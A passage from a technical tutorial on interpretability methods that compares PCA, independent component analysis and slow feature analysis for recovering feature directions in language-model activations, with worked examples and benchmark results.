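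Massive activations can determine the first component. In the first section's example, they raised one coordinate's variance to about 1,000. If the other 4,095 coordinates each have variance one, that coordinate accounts for roughly a fifth of the total variance and becomes the first component. Its scores mostly show which tokens come first in a document.

If the vectors at these tokens are nearly constant, as Sun and colleagues found, they take up only one or two components and leave the others largely intact. They distort explained variance more, because a high share for the first component may reflect only a handful of tokens. Hadid and colleagues warn of similar distortions from high-amplitude sensors and slow drifts. They suggest rescaling when a few channels would otherwise dominate, but not when the differences in amplitude matter to the question.

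### Detection and steering in AxBench

Wu and colleagues tested whether the first principal component of a model's activations on texts about a concept points towards that concept. The table gives averages over two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Trained probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
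| PCA on differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

PCA's detection score is above the chance level of 0.5, which Wu and colleagues call impressive for an unsupervised method. The concepts were not hard to detect, though, since a classifier that only counted words, without using the language model, reached 0.914. PCA did worse on the larger model, scoring 0.56 and 0.62 at its two layers, against 0.71 at both layers of the smaller one.

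PCA's score looks even weaker when the concept is rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative texts, so that only about one text in a hundred contained the concept, and measured F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of positive texts found. At layer 10 of the smaller model, F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.16 for PCA and from 0.92 to 0.71 for the difference of means. PCA's 0.77 was only 0.10 above the F1 from calling every text in the balanced set positive.

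The method in the fourth row, linear artificial tomography, runs PCA on differences between randomly paired activations. It also uses texts without the concept, but as the previous section showed, neither these texts nor the random pairing should matter much. Its small advantage over plain PCA may therefore come from scaling each difference to length one, which limits the influence of very large activations.

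PCA scored 0.105 on steering, less than half the score of the difference of means. All the methods in the table did far worse than asking for the concept in the prompt, which scored 0.894. Although the probe is excellent at detecting concepts, it steers no better than PCA. This would be expected if a probe learns a read vector and steering needs a write direction, but the benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

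### Localisation in MIB

Using only the first component is a severe test of PCA, because the concept may be in a later one. Mueller and colleagues gave PCA a better chance by training a mask that could select any component. For comparison, they trained the same kind of mask on the raw coordinates of the activation. The table shows the percentage of interventions with the predicted effect for five of their settings, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

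| Variable and model | PCA with mask | Raw coordinates with mask | Distributed alignment search | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, easy science questions, Gemma 2 | 64 (81) | 63 (80) | 76 (88) | 43 (74) |
| Continent of a city, Gemma 2 | 63 (70) | 66 (71) | 75 (85) | 48 (62) |
| Carried one in addition, Llama 3.1 | 37 (56) | 47 (58) | 54 (65) | 35 (45) |
| Answer token, simple multiple choice, Gemma 2 | 57 (96) | 84 (99) | 95 (97) | 61 (100) |
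| Answer token, simple multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 | 22 (76) | 46 (94) | 86 (95) | 35 (99) |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that principal components generally fail to improve on raw coordinates. Raw coordinates are a weak baseline because the residual stream's axes are close to an arbitrary set of perpendicular directions, so ordering directions by variance seems to have added little. Distributed alignment search did better in most settings, so better linear directions often existed. Autoencoder features were not clearly better than principal components, doing worse on the science questions and slightly better on the attributes of cities.

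On the simple multiple-choice questions, PCA was sometimes worse than swapping the whole vector. Mueller and colleagues suspect this was because the training set had only about 100 examples. Linear algebra supports this explanation, since 100 centred activations span at most 99 dimensions and give PCA no information about directions outside that span.

However, small samples may not be the whole explanation. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) trained a method that fits a separate local model to each region of activation space, using the benchmark's own training examples. On the multiple-choice task with Gemma, it beat PCA and nearly matched the mask on raw coordinates.

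The methods failed in a different way on the carried one. Every method performed at chance on Gemma, and even the supervised method had limited success on Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have a variable for the carried one, or may represent it nonlinearly. A better choice of linear component would not help in either case.

### Contrast pairs and the mean difference

Many researchers who use PCA for steering apply it to contrast pairs, two inputs that differ in the behaviour of interest. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compare this with simply averaging the differences. Write h₊ and h₋ for the activations of a pair. Their theorem concerns the vector v that best moves each negative activation onto its positive partner, in the sense of minimising

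average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖².

The minimum is at the mean difference, v = average of (h₊ − h₋), for any distribution in which both means are finite. This follows from the fact that the mean minimises average squared distance, which can be proved by expanding the square and setting the derivative to zero. The theorem is only about distances between activations, so whether the model's behaviour follows has to be tested by experiment.

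Centring can remove the shared difference entirely, as in Im and Li's idealised case, where every pair differs by exactly the same vector v*. The mean difference is then v*, so subtracting it leaves nothing and PCA's first component is undefined. Randomising the order within each pair avoids this, because the differences then point both ways and their mean is near zero, as with the contrast pairs in the previous section.

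Im and Li tested the methods on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model with seven sets of two-choice questions, on behaviours such as refusal, corrigibility and wealth seeking. Each pair consists of two texts with the same question but different answer letters at the end. Im and Li added each vector at layer 13, with a multiplier chosen on separate questions, and measured the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour.

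Averaged over the seven behaviours, this probability was 71 per cent when they steered towards the behaviour with the mean difference and 23 per cent when they steered away from it. The two figures were 53 and 42 per cent with the first component of the differences, and 53 and 45 per cent with PCA on the activations themselves. For refusal, steering with the component of the differences had almost no effect, giving 64 per cent in one direction and 63 per cent in the other. The methods ranked similarly on free-form answers, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10. Switching from subtracting the vector to adding it raised the rating by 0.2 to 2.7 points for the mean difference, and changed it by between −0.5 and 0.1 points for PCA on the differences.

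Part of this gap may come from the lengths of the vectors. Im and Li scaled each principal component to length one but left the mean difference at its natural length, and they tried multipliers only up to 3. If the mean difference is much longer than one, the PCA vectors may have been too short to have an effect. Wu and colleagues scaled all their directions to length one and matched the steering strength to each direction's range of scores, and the difference of means still scored more than twice as high as PCA.

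The directions also seem to be wrong. When Im and Li plotted the activations for corrigibility, positive and negative examples separated along a line nearly perpendicular to the PCA vector. The answer letters are a plausible cause. If the desired answer is sometimes A and sometimes B, the letter adds a vector to some differences and subtracts it from others. This vector cancels in the mean, but it can be the direction of greatest variance, which is what PCA finds.

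On questions where the model already preferred the desired answer, adding the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer by 7 to 53 percentage points. The gains came from questions the model would otherwise have got wrong.

### Phantom oscillations

Principal components plotted over time often look like smooth waves. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that these waves can appear even when the data contain no oscillation. Dyer and Kording explain in their commentary that smooth signals, or signals that are shifted copies of one another, are enough to produce them.

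In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) draws 50 random numbers, repeats each one five times to make a jagged staircase of 250 values, and makes 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount with the end wrapped round to the start. The principal components of these copies are sine and cosine waves, although the staircase is not a wave.

The reason is that the covariance between times s and t depends only on their distance. Call it c(s − t), on a circle of T time points. Multiplying this covariance matrix by a cosine wave gives

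Σ_t c(s − t) cos(2πkt/T) = ĉ(k) cos(2πks/T), with ĉ(k) = Σ_τ c(τ) cos(2πkτ/T).

The result is the same wave times a number, so the wave is an eigenvector. The sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue, so PCA can't determine the phase of either, and plotting the two against each other gives a circle. In smooth signals the low frequencies have the most variance, so the first components are slow waves. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives the corresponding result for physical systems whose statistics are the same at every point of a grid.

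In these examples each row of the data is a whole time course, whereas in an activation matrix each row is one token or one layer. The argument still applies because, in the singular value decomposition, the score time courses (the columns of P) are the eigenvectors of XXᵀ, which contains the dot products between activations at different times. If these dot products depend mainly on how far apart the times are, the scores will look like waves.

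PCA can make a random walk look structured. When a walk with many independent coordinates is centred, its first component follows half a cosine wave over time and explains 61 per cent of the variance. The second follows a full cosine wave and explains 15 per cent. Plotted against each other, the two components trace a smooth parabola, which a reader might mistake for a low-dimensional path with a turning point.

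The residual stream resembles such a walk, although the terms its blocks add are neither independent nor equal in size. Fernando and Guitchounts report that it follows a curved path across layers when reduced to fewer dimensions. Such a curve doesn't by itself show that the model computes along it. They also plotted the values of single coordinates against their rates of change and counted about 10.7 rotations per coordinate, versus about zero after shuffling the layers. But shuffling destroys smoothness as well as rotation, so this control can't separate the two. Random walks with the same step lengths would be a fairer comparison.

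PCA is most likely to produce misleading waves when it is fitted to a single document, or to averages over many texts at each position or layer, because the rows then differ mainly in position or layer. The risk is much smaller when the components come from tokens sampled across thousands of unrelated documents. One practical check is to change the window length. Waves from a random walk stretch to fit the window, so doubling the number of tokens doubles their period, while a real oscillation keeps the same period in tokens. A process with real stages can produce a similar curve, so a wave-like plot doesn't rule out real structure.

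### Demixed PCA

Neuroscientists who know the task variables often use demixed PCA (Kobak et al., 2016), a variant of PCA that uses labels. It first averages the recordings to isolate x_task, the part of the activity that depends on one variable, such as the stimulus or the animal's decision. It then finds read vectors D and write directions F that reconstruct x_task from the full activity x, by minimising the average of ‖x_task − FDx‖². Unlike ordinary PCA, it allows the read and write directions to differ. In the running example, x_task is z₁a₁, and the one-component solution has read vector w and write direction a₁, up to scale, and reconstructs x_task exactly. But computing x_task requires the value of z₁ at every token, which an unsupervised method does not have.

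## Independent component analysis, which finds the directions that look least Gaussian

PCA missed the task variable's exact directions in the running example because it uses only the covariance and gives each component the same vector for reading and writing. ICA also uses the shape of the distribution along each direction, and it returns separate read and write directions. The basic theory dates mainly from the 1990s, according to *Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013), a review of later work. The tutorial by Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) covers uses such as removing artefacts from brain recordings and finding hidden factors in financial data.

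### The model and what whitening leaves to find

ICA assumes that every activation is a weighted sum of d fixed vectors,

x = As = s₁a₁ + … + s_d a_d.

The columns a_j of the matrix A are write directions. The sources s_j are numbers that change from token to token, and the researcher knows neither A nor the sources. ICA also assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that the values of some give no information about the others. Uncorrelated sources could still depend on one another nonlinearly. The running example fits this model, with z₁ and z₂ as its sources.

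Doubling a source and halving its write direction leaves x unchanged, so the data can't determine a source's scale. The data also can't determine a source's sign or the order of the sources. By convention every source has variance one, so the sources in the example are z₁ and z₂/3, with write directions a₁ and 3a₂.

The first section showed that whitening reduces the search to a rotation, which can't be determined from the covariance. That rotation is KA (possibly combined with a reflection), because Kx = (KA)s and both Kx and s have identity covariance. Whitening therefore reduces the number of unknowns from the d² entries of a general d-by-d matrix to the d(d − 1)/2 angles of a rotation, which is a single angle in two dimensions.

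To find the rotation, ICA relies on the central limit theorem. As Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, put it, variables that are added together tend towards a normal distribution, so ICA looks for the projections that are furthest from one. Excess kurtosis shows why this works. For a variable y with mean zero and variance one, it is the average of y⁴ minus 3, which is zero for a Gaussian. Take a unit vector in the whitened space whose coordinates along the sources are q₁, …, q_d. The projection onto it is y = Σ q_j s_j, and if source j has excess kurtosis κ_j, independence gives

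excess kurtosis of y = Σ q_j⁴ κ_j.

The squares q_j² add up to one, so the fourth powers add up to less than one unless the vector points exactly along one source. So the excess kurtosis of a mixture can't be larger in magnitude than that of its most extreme source. An equal mixture of 100 sources with the same excess kurtosis has one hundredth of that excess kurtosis. A random direction in a large activation space mixes many features, so its values look almost Gaussian.

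### Solving the running example

The task variable z₁ is always +1 or −1, so its fourth power is always 1 and its excess kurtosis is −2, the lowest possible value. The Gaussian nuisance variable z₂ has an excess kurtosis of zero. A projection at angle t from z₁ in the whitened plane is cos t · z₁ + sin t · z₂/3, and its excess kurtosis is −2cos⁴t by the formula.

| Projection | Angle t | Correlation with z₁ | Excess kurtosis |
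|---|---|---|---|
| Task variable | 0° | 1 | −2 |
| PCA's second component | 10.3° | 0.98 | −1.87 |
| Equal mixture | 45° | 0.71 | −0.5 |
| PCA's first component | 79.7° | 0.18 | −0.002 |
| Nuisance | 90° | 0 | 0 |

The extreme lies exactly at z₁. To get the directions in the original coordinates, whiten with the two principal components, which puts z₁ along the unit vector (0.178, 0.984). Then

read vector: Kᵀ(0.178, 0.984) = (1, −0.577)

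write direction: K⁻¹(0.178, 0.984) = (1, 0).

These are w and a₁ from the first section. The answer doesn't depend on the variances, because whitening removes them. When both features have variance one, PCA returns an equal mixture of the two, but ICA still returns w and a₁.

ICA returns its components in no meaningful order, so whether this counts as ranked recovery depends on how we sort them. z₁ comes first if we sort by absolute excess kurtosis, but last if we sort from highest kurtosis to lowest. Yamagiwa and colleagues sort by skewness, which can't rank these two features because it is zero for both.

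If z₁ is also Gaussian, with its variance and autocorrelation unchanged, the excess kurtosis is zero at every angle. Other measures of shape don't help, because the joint density of two independent Gaussians with variance one is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. ICA still returns two components, at an angle set by sampling noise. One of them will have a correlation of at least 0.71 with z₁, but only because two perpendicular axes in a plane can't both be more than 45° from a given direction. With thousands of dimensions, even the best component could be almost unrelated to z₁. The persistence of z₁ would still distinguish it from the nuisance, but ICA doesn't use token order.

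ICA still works if one source is Gaussian, because only one perpendicular direction remains once it has found all the others. Miettinen (2017) therefore allows at most one Gaussian source in the lecture slides *Independent Component Analysis Part II*. The write directions also remain identifiable in noisy data if the sources are independent and non-Gaussian, according to the brain-imaging study *A Simple and Objective Method for Reproducible Resting State Network (RSN) Detection*.

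Most features of language models probably look quite unlike z₁, because they are inactive on most tokens. A feature that is 1 on a fraction p of tokens and 0 on the rest has an excess kurtosis of

1/(p(1 − p)) − 6.

The excess kurtosis of a two-valued feature that is present with probability p is −2 for p = 0.5 but 95 for p = 0.01, since rare large values make heavy tails. At p = 0.21 it is zero, so a search based on kurtosis can't detect the feature, even though its distribution is far from Gaussian. Task variables that divide the data about evenly, such as whether a statement is true, are harder to find this way than rare ones. If a projection gives a weight of only 0.3 to a feature with an excess kurtosis of 300, that feature adds 2.4, enough to cancel the −2 of a balanced variable.

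### FastICA step by step

The usual algorithm is FastICA. With kurtosis as the measure, it works as follows.

1. Centre and whiten the activations.
2. Choose a random unit vector q for each component.
3. Compute the projection y = q · Kx for every activation, and replace q with the average of y³Kx, minus 3q.
4. Rescale q to length one. With several components, also make their vectors perpendicular to one another.
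5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the vectors stop turning, ignoring changes of sign.
6. Convert each vector into a read vector Kᵀq and a write direction K⁻¹q.

In coordinates along the sources, the average in step 3 is κ_jq_j³ + 3q_j, so subtracting 3q leaves κ_jq_j³. The update therefore cubes each coordinate and multiplies the result by that source's excess kurtosis. In the running example, the nuisance's coordinate becomes zero, and one step reaches z₁ from any starting angle except 90°. With two equally non-Gaussian sources and a start 30° from one of them, three steps shrink the angle to 10.9°, then 0.4°, then 0.00002°. Unlike gradient descent, the method needs no step size.

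Kurtosis is sensitive to outliers because it depends on the fourth power of each value. If one activation in a million has the value 100 along an otherwise Gaussian direction with variance one, the excess kurtosis rises from 0 to about 98. Hyvärinen showed in *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis* that almost any error function can replace kurtosis, including ones that resist outliers. A common choice is log cosh y, which grows only linearly when y is large, so the same outlier changes its average by about 0.0001. This average is 0.375 for a Gaussian and 0.434 for z₁, so log cosh also separates the two features. However, it can fail on some artificial distributions for which kurtosis provably works, given enough data.

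### Word embeddings

Yamagiwa and colleagues applied FastICA to word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. In 300-dimensional English embeddings, the words with the highest scores on a component usually shared a theme, such as food or cars. The word *ferrari* scored high on a component for cars and another for Italian things.

Yamagiwa and colleagues checked this with a word-intrusion test, which mixes an unrelated word into a component's top five words and measures how clearly it stands out. ICA scored 1.57, PCA 1.13, and varimax, an older rotation method, 1.26. They whitened the PCA scores as well, so ICA and PCA differed only by a rotation. ICA's improvement over PCA must therefore come from its choice of rotation, which the covariance does not determine.

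Yamagiwa and colleagues also ran ICA separately on embeddings of seven languages and found components with the same meanings in each, including first names, ships and the sea, and plants. PCA components matched much less well across languages. Finding the components required no translations, although matching them between languages did. When the researchers used the components to translate words from English, the first guess was right 19 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for PCA and 85 per cent for a supervised linear map. After they distorted each language's embeddings with a random linear map, ICA's accuracy barely changed, while a supervised rotation's accuracy fell from 85 to 19 per cent. ICA withstands this because whitening undoes any invertible linear distortion except for a rotation, which ICA then finds.

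Similar components also appeared in the transformer BERT and in image models. This agreement between separately trained models is good evidence that the components are not a chance result of a single fit.

### An early comparison with sparse autoencoders

The first test of ICA on a language model's residual stream seemed unfavorable. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) compared autoencoder features with ICA, PCA, random directions and raw coordinates in Pythia-70M, a small transformer. For each direction, GPT-4 wrote a description from texts that strongly activated it, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the direction's values on other texts. The interpretability score was the correlation between predicted and actual values.

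ICA was the best of the alternatives to the autoencoder, though autoencoder features scored far higher in the early layers. The two methods were comparable in layer 4, and the autoencoder had almost no advantage in the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues also considered whether ICA and PCA scored lower because their components are active on about half of all tokens. Allowing only a few components to be active at a time closed just a small part of the gap.

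They attribute ICA's relative success to its search for heavy tails, since directions with higher kurtosis tended to have higher interpretability scores. The correlation was weak, though, at 0.24 in their text and 0.15 in their table.

### Making ICA converge on language models

Autoencoders soon became the standard method, and ICA received little further attention. Liu and Han returned to it in 2026, partly because autoencoders can take so much computing power to train. Training the Gemma Scope collection of autoencoders took more than 20 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Liu and Han also argue that Cunningham and colleagues used an unoptimised ICA routine that works poorly on transformer activations.

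Liu and Han fitted ICA to each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using the log cosh measure and running FastICA on graphics processors. They divided every activation by its length and relaxed the convergence test. A layer normally fails the test if even one component is still changing direction, but their fallback rule passes it once 95 per cent of the components have settled and marks the rest as unstable. The table shows how many of GPT-2's 12 layers passed.

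| Activations per layer | Raw, standard rule | Normalised, standard rule | Raw, with fallback | Normalised, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million activations, the two changes together raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10 and cut total iterations by 21.5 per cent. But convergence is weak evidence that the components are real. With normalised rows, the standard rule accepted 9 layers when Liu and Han used only 1,000 activations, barely more than the model's 768 dimensions. With so few points in so many dimensions, many projections can look non-Gaussian by chance.

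If a layer fails both rules, Liu and Han halve the number of components and try again. Standard FastICA reduces the number by keeping only the highest-variance principal components when it whitens the data. In the running example, going from two components to one would discard nearly all of z₁ before the search for non-Gaussian directions began. A layer with fewer components may therefore be missing the kind of low-variance task variable that ICA is meant to find.

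Normalisation also has a drawback, because dividing x by its length multiplies all the sources at a token by the same factor, which makes them dependent. This effect should be small where most activations have similar lengths.

### What the components respond to

Liu and Han first compared the excess kurtosis of projections onto ICA's read vectors, random directions and directions from published autoencoders. Projections onto random directions were close to Gaussian, those onto autoencoder directions were less so, and those onto ICA's read vectors were the least Gaussian. This shows that the optimisation worked, but it is weak evidence about which method finds better features, because ICA searches for non-Gaussian projections and should therefore score highest. The comparison also uses the autoencoders' write directions as if they were read vectors. In the running example, projecting onto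 the write direction a₁ gives an excess kurtosis of −0.19, whereas the read vector for the same feature gives −2.

Human inspection is more informative. Liu and Han drew 50 settled components at random from each model and had annotators describe the side of each component, positive or negative, with the strongest score. The annotators read high-scoring texts, then wrote new prompts that should or should not activate the component. For one GPT-2 component, the annotators proposed the label "gaming language". The component scored 21.5 on advice about a video game and 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner.

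The annotators gave confident labels to 127 of the 150 components and less confident ones to 15. For the other 8, they found no label they considered reliable. A second expert tested the 127 confident labels with new prompts and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported. The second expert saw the original labels and wrote prompts to test them, so this was not a blind replication. The study also lacks a control in which annotators label random directions, principal components or autoencoder features by the same procedure. It shows that people can usually describe an ICA component, but not that they can do so more often than with the alternatives.

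Low kurtosis may help explain the failures. In the appendix, six of the eight unclear components have an excess kurtosis between −1.1 and 1.2, lower than almost all the confidently labelled ones. ICA returns as many components as requested, so once the clearly non-Gaussian directions run out, the remaining components may be close to arbitrary. The component at −1.1 is the only one in the sample with a negative value. It also needed more than 11 tokens of context, so it may be a persistent variable similar to z₁, but the annotators couldn't tell what it tracked.

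Liu and Han measured how much context each component needs. For each component, they took the 20 or so tokens where it scored most strongly and reran the model on only the last token of the text, then the last two, and so on up to 11. The context length is the fewest tokens needed for the component to return to the 15 strongest with the same sign. In early layers most components needed only the token itself. Components with the longest contexts were often most common in the middle layers.

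| Component | Model | Average context length | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "after" | GPT-2 Small | 1 | 298 |
| The word "data" | Gemma 2 2B | 1 | 234 |
| Video-game discourse | GPT-2 Small | 3.2 | 31 |
| Cryptography and computer security | Gemma 2 2B | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Reference to one of two recent alternatives | Gemma 2 2B | 8.6 | 9.8 |

In the three models, the rank correlation between context length and excess kurtosis across all components ranged from −0.41 to −0.50. Liu and Han suggest this is one reason high-kurtosis features are easier to interpret, since the word or phrase that triggers them is visible in every example. The correlation is a drawback when searching for a task variable, because sorting by kurtosis puts word detectors first, and variables that the model has to infer from context tend to come much further down.

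### Comparison with PCA and autoencoders on SAEBench

For sparse probing, Liu and Han split each ICA component into its positive and negative sides so that the benchmark could treat each side as a feature, and they averaged the results over two layers of each model. ICA was competitive with published autoencoders and consistently better than PCA. On one layer of Gemma, it also beat autoencoders with smaller dictionaries. Liu and Han plot the accuracies but don't tabulate them, so small differences are hard to judge.

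ICA's advantage over PCA suggests that non-Gaussianity is a better guide to single features than variance, since both methods span the same space when they keep all d dimensions. This result concerns component recovery, not ranked recovery.

In targeted probe perturbation, ICA did better than the autoencoders when the test removed a small or moderate number of features. As the number grew, the autoencoders caught up and sometimes did better. ICA has far fewer components, so removing the same number takes out a much larger share of the activation. ICA is well suited to this test because it subtracts each component along its write direction. Liu and Han advise against relying on this test alone, citing Chanin's criticism of it.

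Liu and Han leave steering to future work, so we don't yet know whether adding an ICA write direction changes behaviour as effectively as adding a difference of class means.

They also looked for the closest autoencoder direction to each ICA component. Among the components that annotators had labelled, the median cosine was 0.42 to 0.44 in the three models, and individual values ranged from about 0.1 to 0.75. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 30,000 others would have a cosine of about 0.15. The typical ICA component has a much closer match than that, but it is far from a copy of an autoencoder feature. Where the match was moderate or close, the autoencoder feature usually responded to the text on which the ICA component scored highest.

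Liu and Han interpret the poorly matched components as structure that no single autoencoder feature captures well. But the components with the weakest matches in Gemma and Qwen could be near-Gaussian leftovers, since their excess kurtosis is 0.5 and 1.0 respectively and the annotators had low confidence in both labels. GPT-2's weakest match better supports their interpretation. It is a component for the word "water", with a confident label and an excess kurtosis of 6.7.

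The two methods also differ in how long their features stay active. In a passage about a visit to a bank, the autoencoder features mostly peaked at single words, whereas one ICA component rose at "bank" and stayed active around "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash".

### When features depend on one another

Real features are unlikely to be independent. Texts about rivers also mention water, and a token can't be both a verb and a comma. Suppose that the nuisance in the running example tends to be higher inside quotations, so that z₂ = z₁ + g, where g is independent Gaussian noise. Then

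x = z₁(a₁ + a₂) + g a₂.

ICA still reads z₁ perfectly, because g and z₁ are independent. But the write direction it returns is a₁ + a₂, which lies at 30° instead of 0°. Adding it to an activation would change both features. The review *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning* describes the general problem that the mixing matrix can absorb a dependence between components. Nobody could tell from the activations alone whether one feature writes along 30° or two correlated features write along 0° and 60°.

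In other cases the read vectors are also inaccurate. After whitening, the correlation between two projections equals the cosine of the angle between their directions. Two features with a correlation of 0.5 therefore lie 60 degrees apart, but FastICA keeps its components perpendicular. It can match one feature exactly and miss the other by 30 degrees, or miss each by 15. With a correlation of 0.9, sharing the error equally leaves each component 32 degrees off. Individual components are therefore least reliable for groups of features that usually occur together.

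### Stability across runs

Liu and Han call a component stable when its direction stops changing within a single run. A second run from another random start, or on another sample of text, might converge on a different component, because a space with many weakly non-Gaussian directions can have many possible solutions.

More data reduces the risk of finding chance patterns. Yamagiwa and colleagues argue that the risk is greatest when the ratio of dimensions to samples is high, and that their ratio of 0.006 is safe. Liu and Han's ratio for GPT-2 is below 0.001, but their million tokens come from 10,000 documents, about a hundred tokens from each. For a component that follows the topic, tokens from the same document are close to repeated measurements, so the effective sample size is nearer to 10,000.

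Running ICA separately on two halves of the documents would test this directly. A researcher could match components between the halves by correlating their scores on a third set of texts, and keep only those that appear in both. Stopping early seems to matter less. Yamagiwa and colleagues raised the limit from 100 to 10,000 iterations, which improved the word-intrusion score from 1.42 to 1.55, but even the lower score was above those of PCA and varimax.

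### More features than dimensions

Superposition would limit ICA, as it would any method that returns at most d components. For GPT-2 Small, d is 768, while published autoencoders for the same model have tens of thousands of features.

A small example shows how badly this can go. Put three independent features in a plane, with write directions at 0°, 60° and 120°, and give each variance one and the same large excess kurtosis κ. The covariance is the same in every direction, so the data are already white up to scale. At any angle, the fourth powers of the three cosines add up to 9/8 and the variance is 3/2, so the excess kurtosis of the projection is

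(9/8)κ / (3/2)² = κ/2.

Every direction has the same kurtosis, so kurtosis can't be used to locate the features. If the features are sparse, though, a scatter plot would show three distinct lines of points. Overcomplete versions of ICA try to recover such features from other statistics. Standard ICA can still find a feature that is much more heavy-tailed than whatever overlaps with it, which may be why so many of the components in Liu and Han's sample respond to a single word.

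## Slow feature analysis, which finds the directions that change least from token to token

ICA could not find the task variable once the variable's values were Gaussian, although those values still persisted from token to token. Slow feature analysis (SFA), which Laurenz Wiskott and Terrence Sejnowski introduced in 2002, looks for this persistence. The usual motivation comes from vision. The light reaching one receptor in the eye fluctuates quickly, while the objects in view change slowly, so a slowly varying output is more likely to reflect the objects. According to *A biologically plausible neural network for Slow Feature Analysis* (Windolf, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2020), SFA trained on natural image sequences produced outputs that resemble the responses of cells in early visual processing, and hierarchical networks of SFA trained on a rat's simulated view learned the rat's position and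 orientation.

### The slowness objective

Wiskott and Sejnowski's full method first adds products of the input coordinates as extra inputs, a step that a later section covers. Without it the method is linear SFA, in which every output is a projection y = w · x. The method looks for the read vector w that minimises

Δ(y) = average of (y_{t+1} − y_t)².

The output must have mean zero and variance one, and it must be uncorrelated with the outputs already found. The variance condition rules out w = 0, which would otherwise be the best solution because its output never changes. The last condition prevents the method from returning the same output repeatedly.

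Let D be the covariance of the changes x_{t+1} − x_t. The mean squared change of the output is then wᵀDw, and its variance is wᵀCw. Minimising the first while holding the second at one gives

Dw = λCw.

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, in which the covariance C replaces the identity matrix of the ordinary problem. Multiplying both sides by wᵀ gives λ = Δ(y), so the slowest output corresponds to the smallest eigenvalue. The later outputs correspond to the next eigenvalues in increasing order, and their vectors automatically satisfy the zero-correlation condition.

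Slowness is closely related to autocorrelation. Expanding the square in the objective gives two variances, each equal to one, minus twice the average product of neighbouring values. That average product is the lag-one autocorrelation ρ, so

Δ(y) = 2(1 − ρ).

An output that never changes within a document has a slowness value of 0. If neighbouring values are unrelated the value is 2, and if the output flips its sign at every token the value is 4. In terms of the lagged covariance C₁, the same eigenvalue problem reads

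½(C₁ + C₁ᵀ)w = ρCw,

and SFA takes the vectors with the largest ρ.

In practice one can solve it with whitening and PCA:

1. Centre and whiten the activations.
2. Subtract each whitened activation from the next one in the same document.
3. Run PCA on these differences, and sort the components from the smallest variance to the largest.
4. Convert each component q into a read vector Kᵀq and a write direction K⁻¹q, as in ICA.

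Unlike FastICA, this needs no random starting point and no convergence test.

### Solving the running example

In the running example, the only non-zero entry of C₁ is the 0.9 in its top-left corner. For the read vector w = (1, −0.577) from the first section, C₁w is (0.9, 0) and Cw is (1, 0), so w solves the problem with ρ = 0.9 and has a slowness value of 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.2. A direct count gives the same value, because z₁ changes by 2 on 5 per cent of tokens and its mean squared change is therefore 0.05 × 2² = 0.2. The other solution is (0, 0.385), which reads z₂/3 and has a slowness value of 2.

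| Projection | Autocorrelation | Slowness value |
|---|---|---|
| SFA's first output (task variable, read at −30°) | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| PCA's second component (−32.9°) | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Write direction a₁ (0°) | 0.28 | 1.45 |
| PCA's first component (57.1°) | 0.03 | 1.94 |
| SFA's second output (nuisance, read at 90°) | 0 | 2.00 |

SFA therefore reads the task variable at exactly −30°, and multiplying w by C gives the correct write direction a₁. SFA also ranks the task variable first by slowness, whereas neither PCA nor ICA sorted by skewness could rank it first. As with ICA, the result doesn't depend on the variances. It also doesn't depend on the shape of the distributions, because SFA uses only averages of products of two values, so a Gaussian z₁ with the same autocorrelation would give the same result.

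SFA can't separate the signal from a nuisance that is equally persistent. Suppose z₂ also has an autocorrelation of 0.9. Then C₁ = 0.9C, so every direction in the plane has a slowness value of 0.2, and the ones the software returns depend on sampling noise. If z₂ has an autocorrelation of 0.95 instead, SFA still finds both read vectors exactly, but it ranks the nuisance first.

In the earlier variant where the nuisance depends on the task variable, SFA, like ICA, reads z₁ perfectly but returns the wrong write direction.

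With thousands of dimensions, some directions look slow by chance. In pure noise with d dimensions and n tokens, where n is much larger than d, the highest apparent lag-one autocorrelation is about √(2d/n). For the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, this is about 0.2 with 100,000 tokens and 0.03 with four million. Researchers should therefore measure the slowness of each direction on documents that they did not use to find it.

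Massive activations can hide slow variables because they appear as isolated spikes along the token axis. If a coordinate contains both a slow variable of variance one and a spike of 1,000 at one token in a thousand, its autocorrelation falls to almost zero. Leaving out the first token of each document avoids most of this problem.

### The relation to ICA

Linear SFA is a kind of ICA. Windolf and colleagues note that it is equivalent to time-lagged ICA (TICA), which researchers who simulate molecules use to find the projections with the highest autocorrelation at a chosen lag. Blaschke, Berkes and Wiskott examined the relation between SFA and ICA in 2006.

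To see why slowness can do the work of non-Gaussianity, suppose that activations follow the ICA model x = As, with sources of variance one. Suppose also that different sources are uncorrelated, both at the same token and at neighbouring tokens. Then

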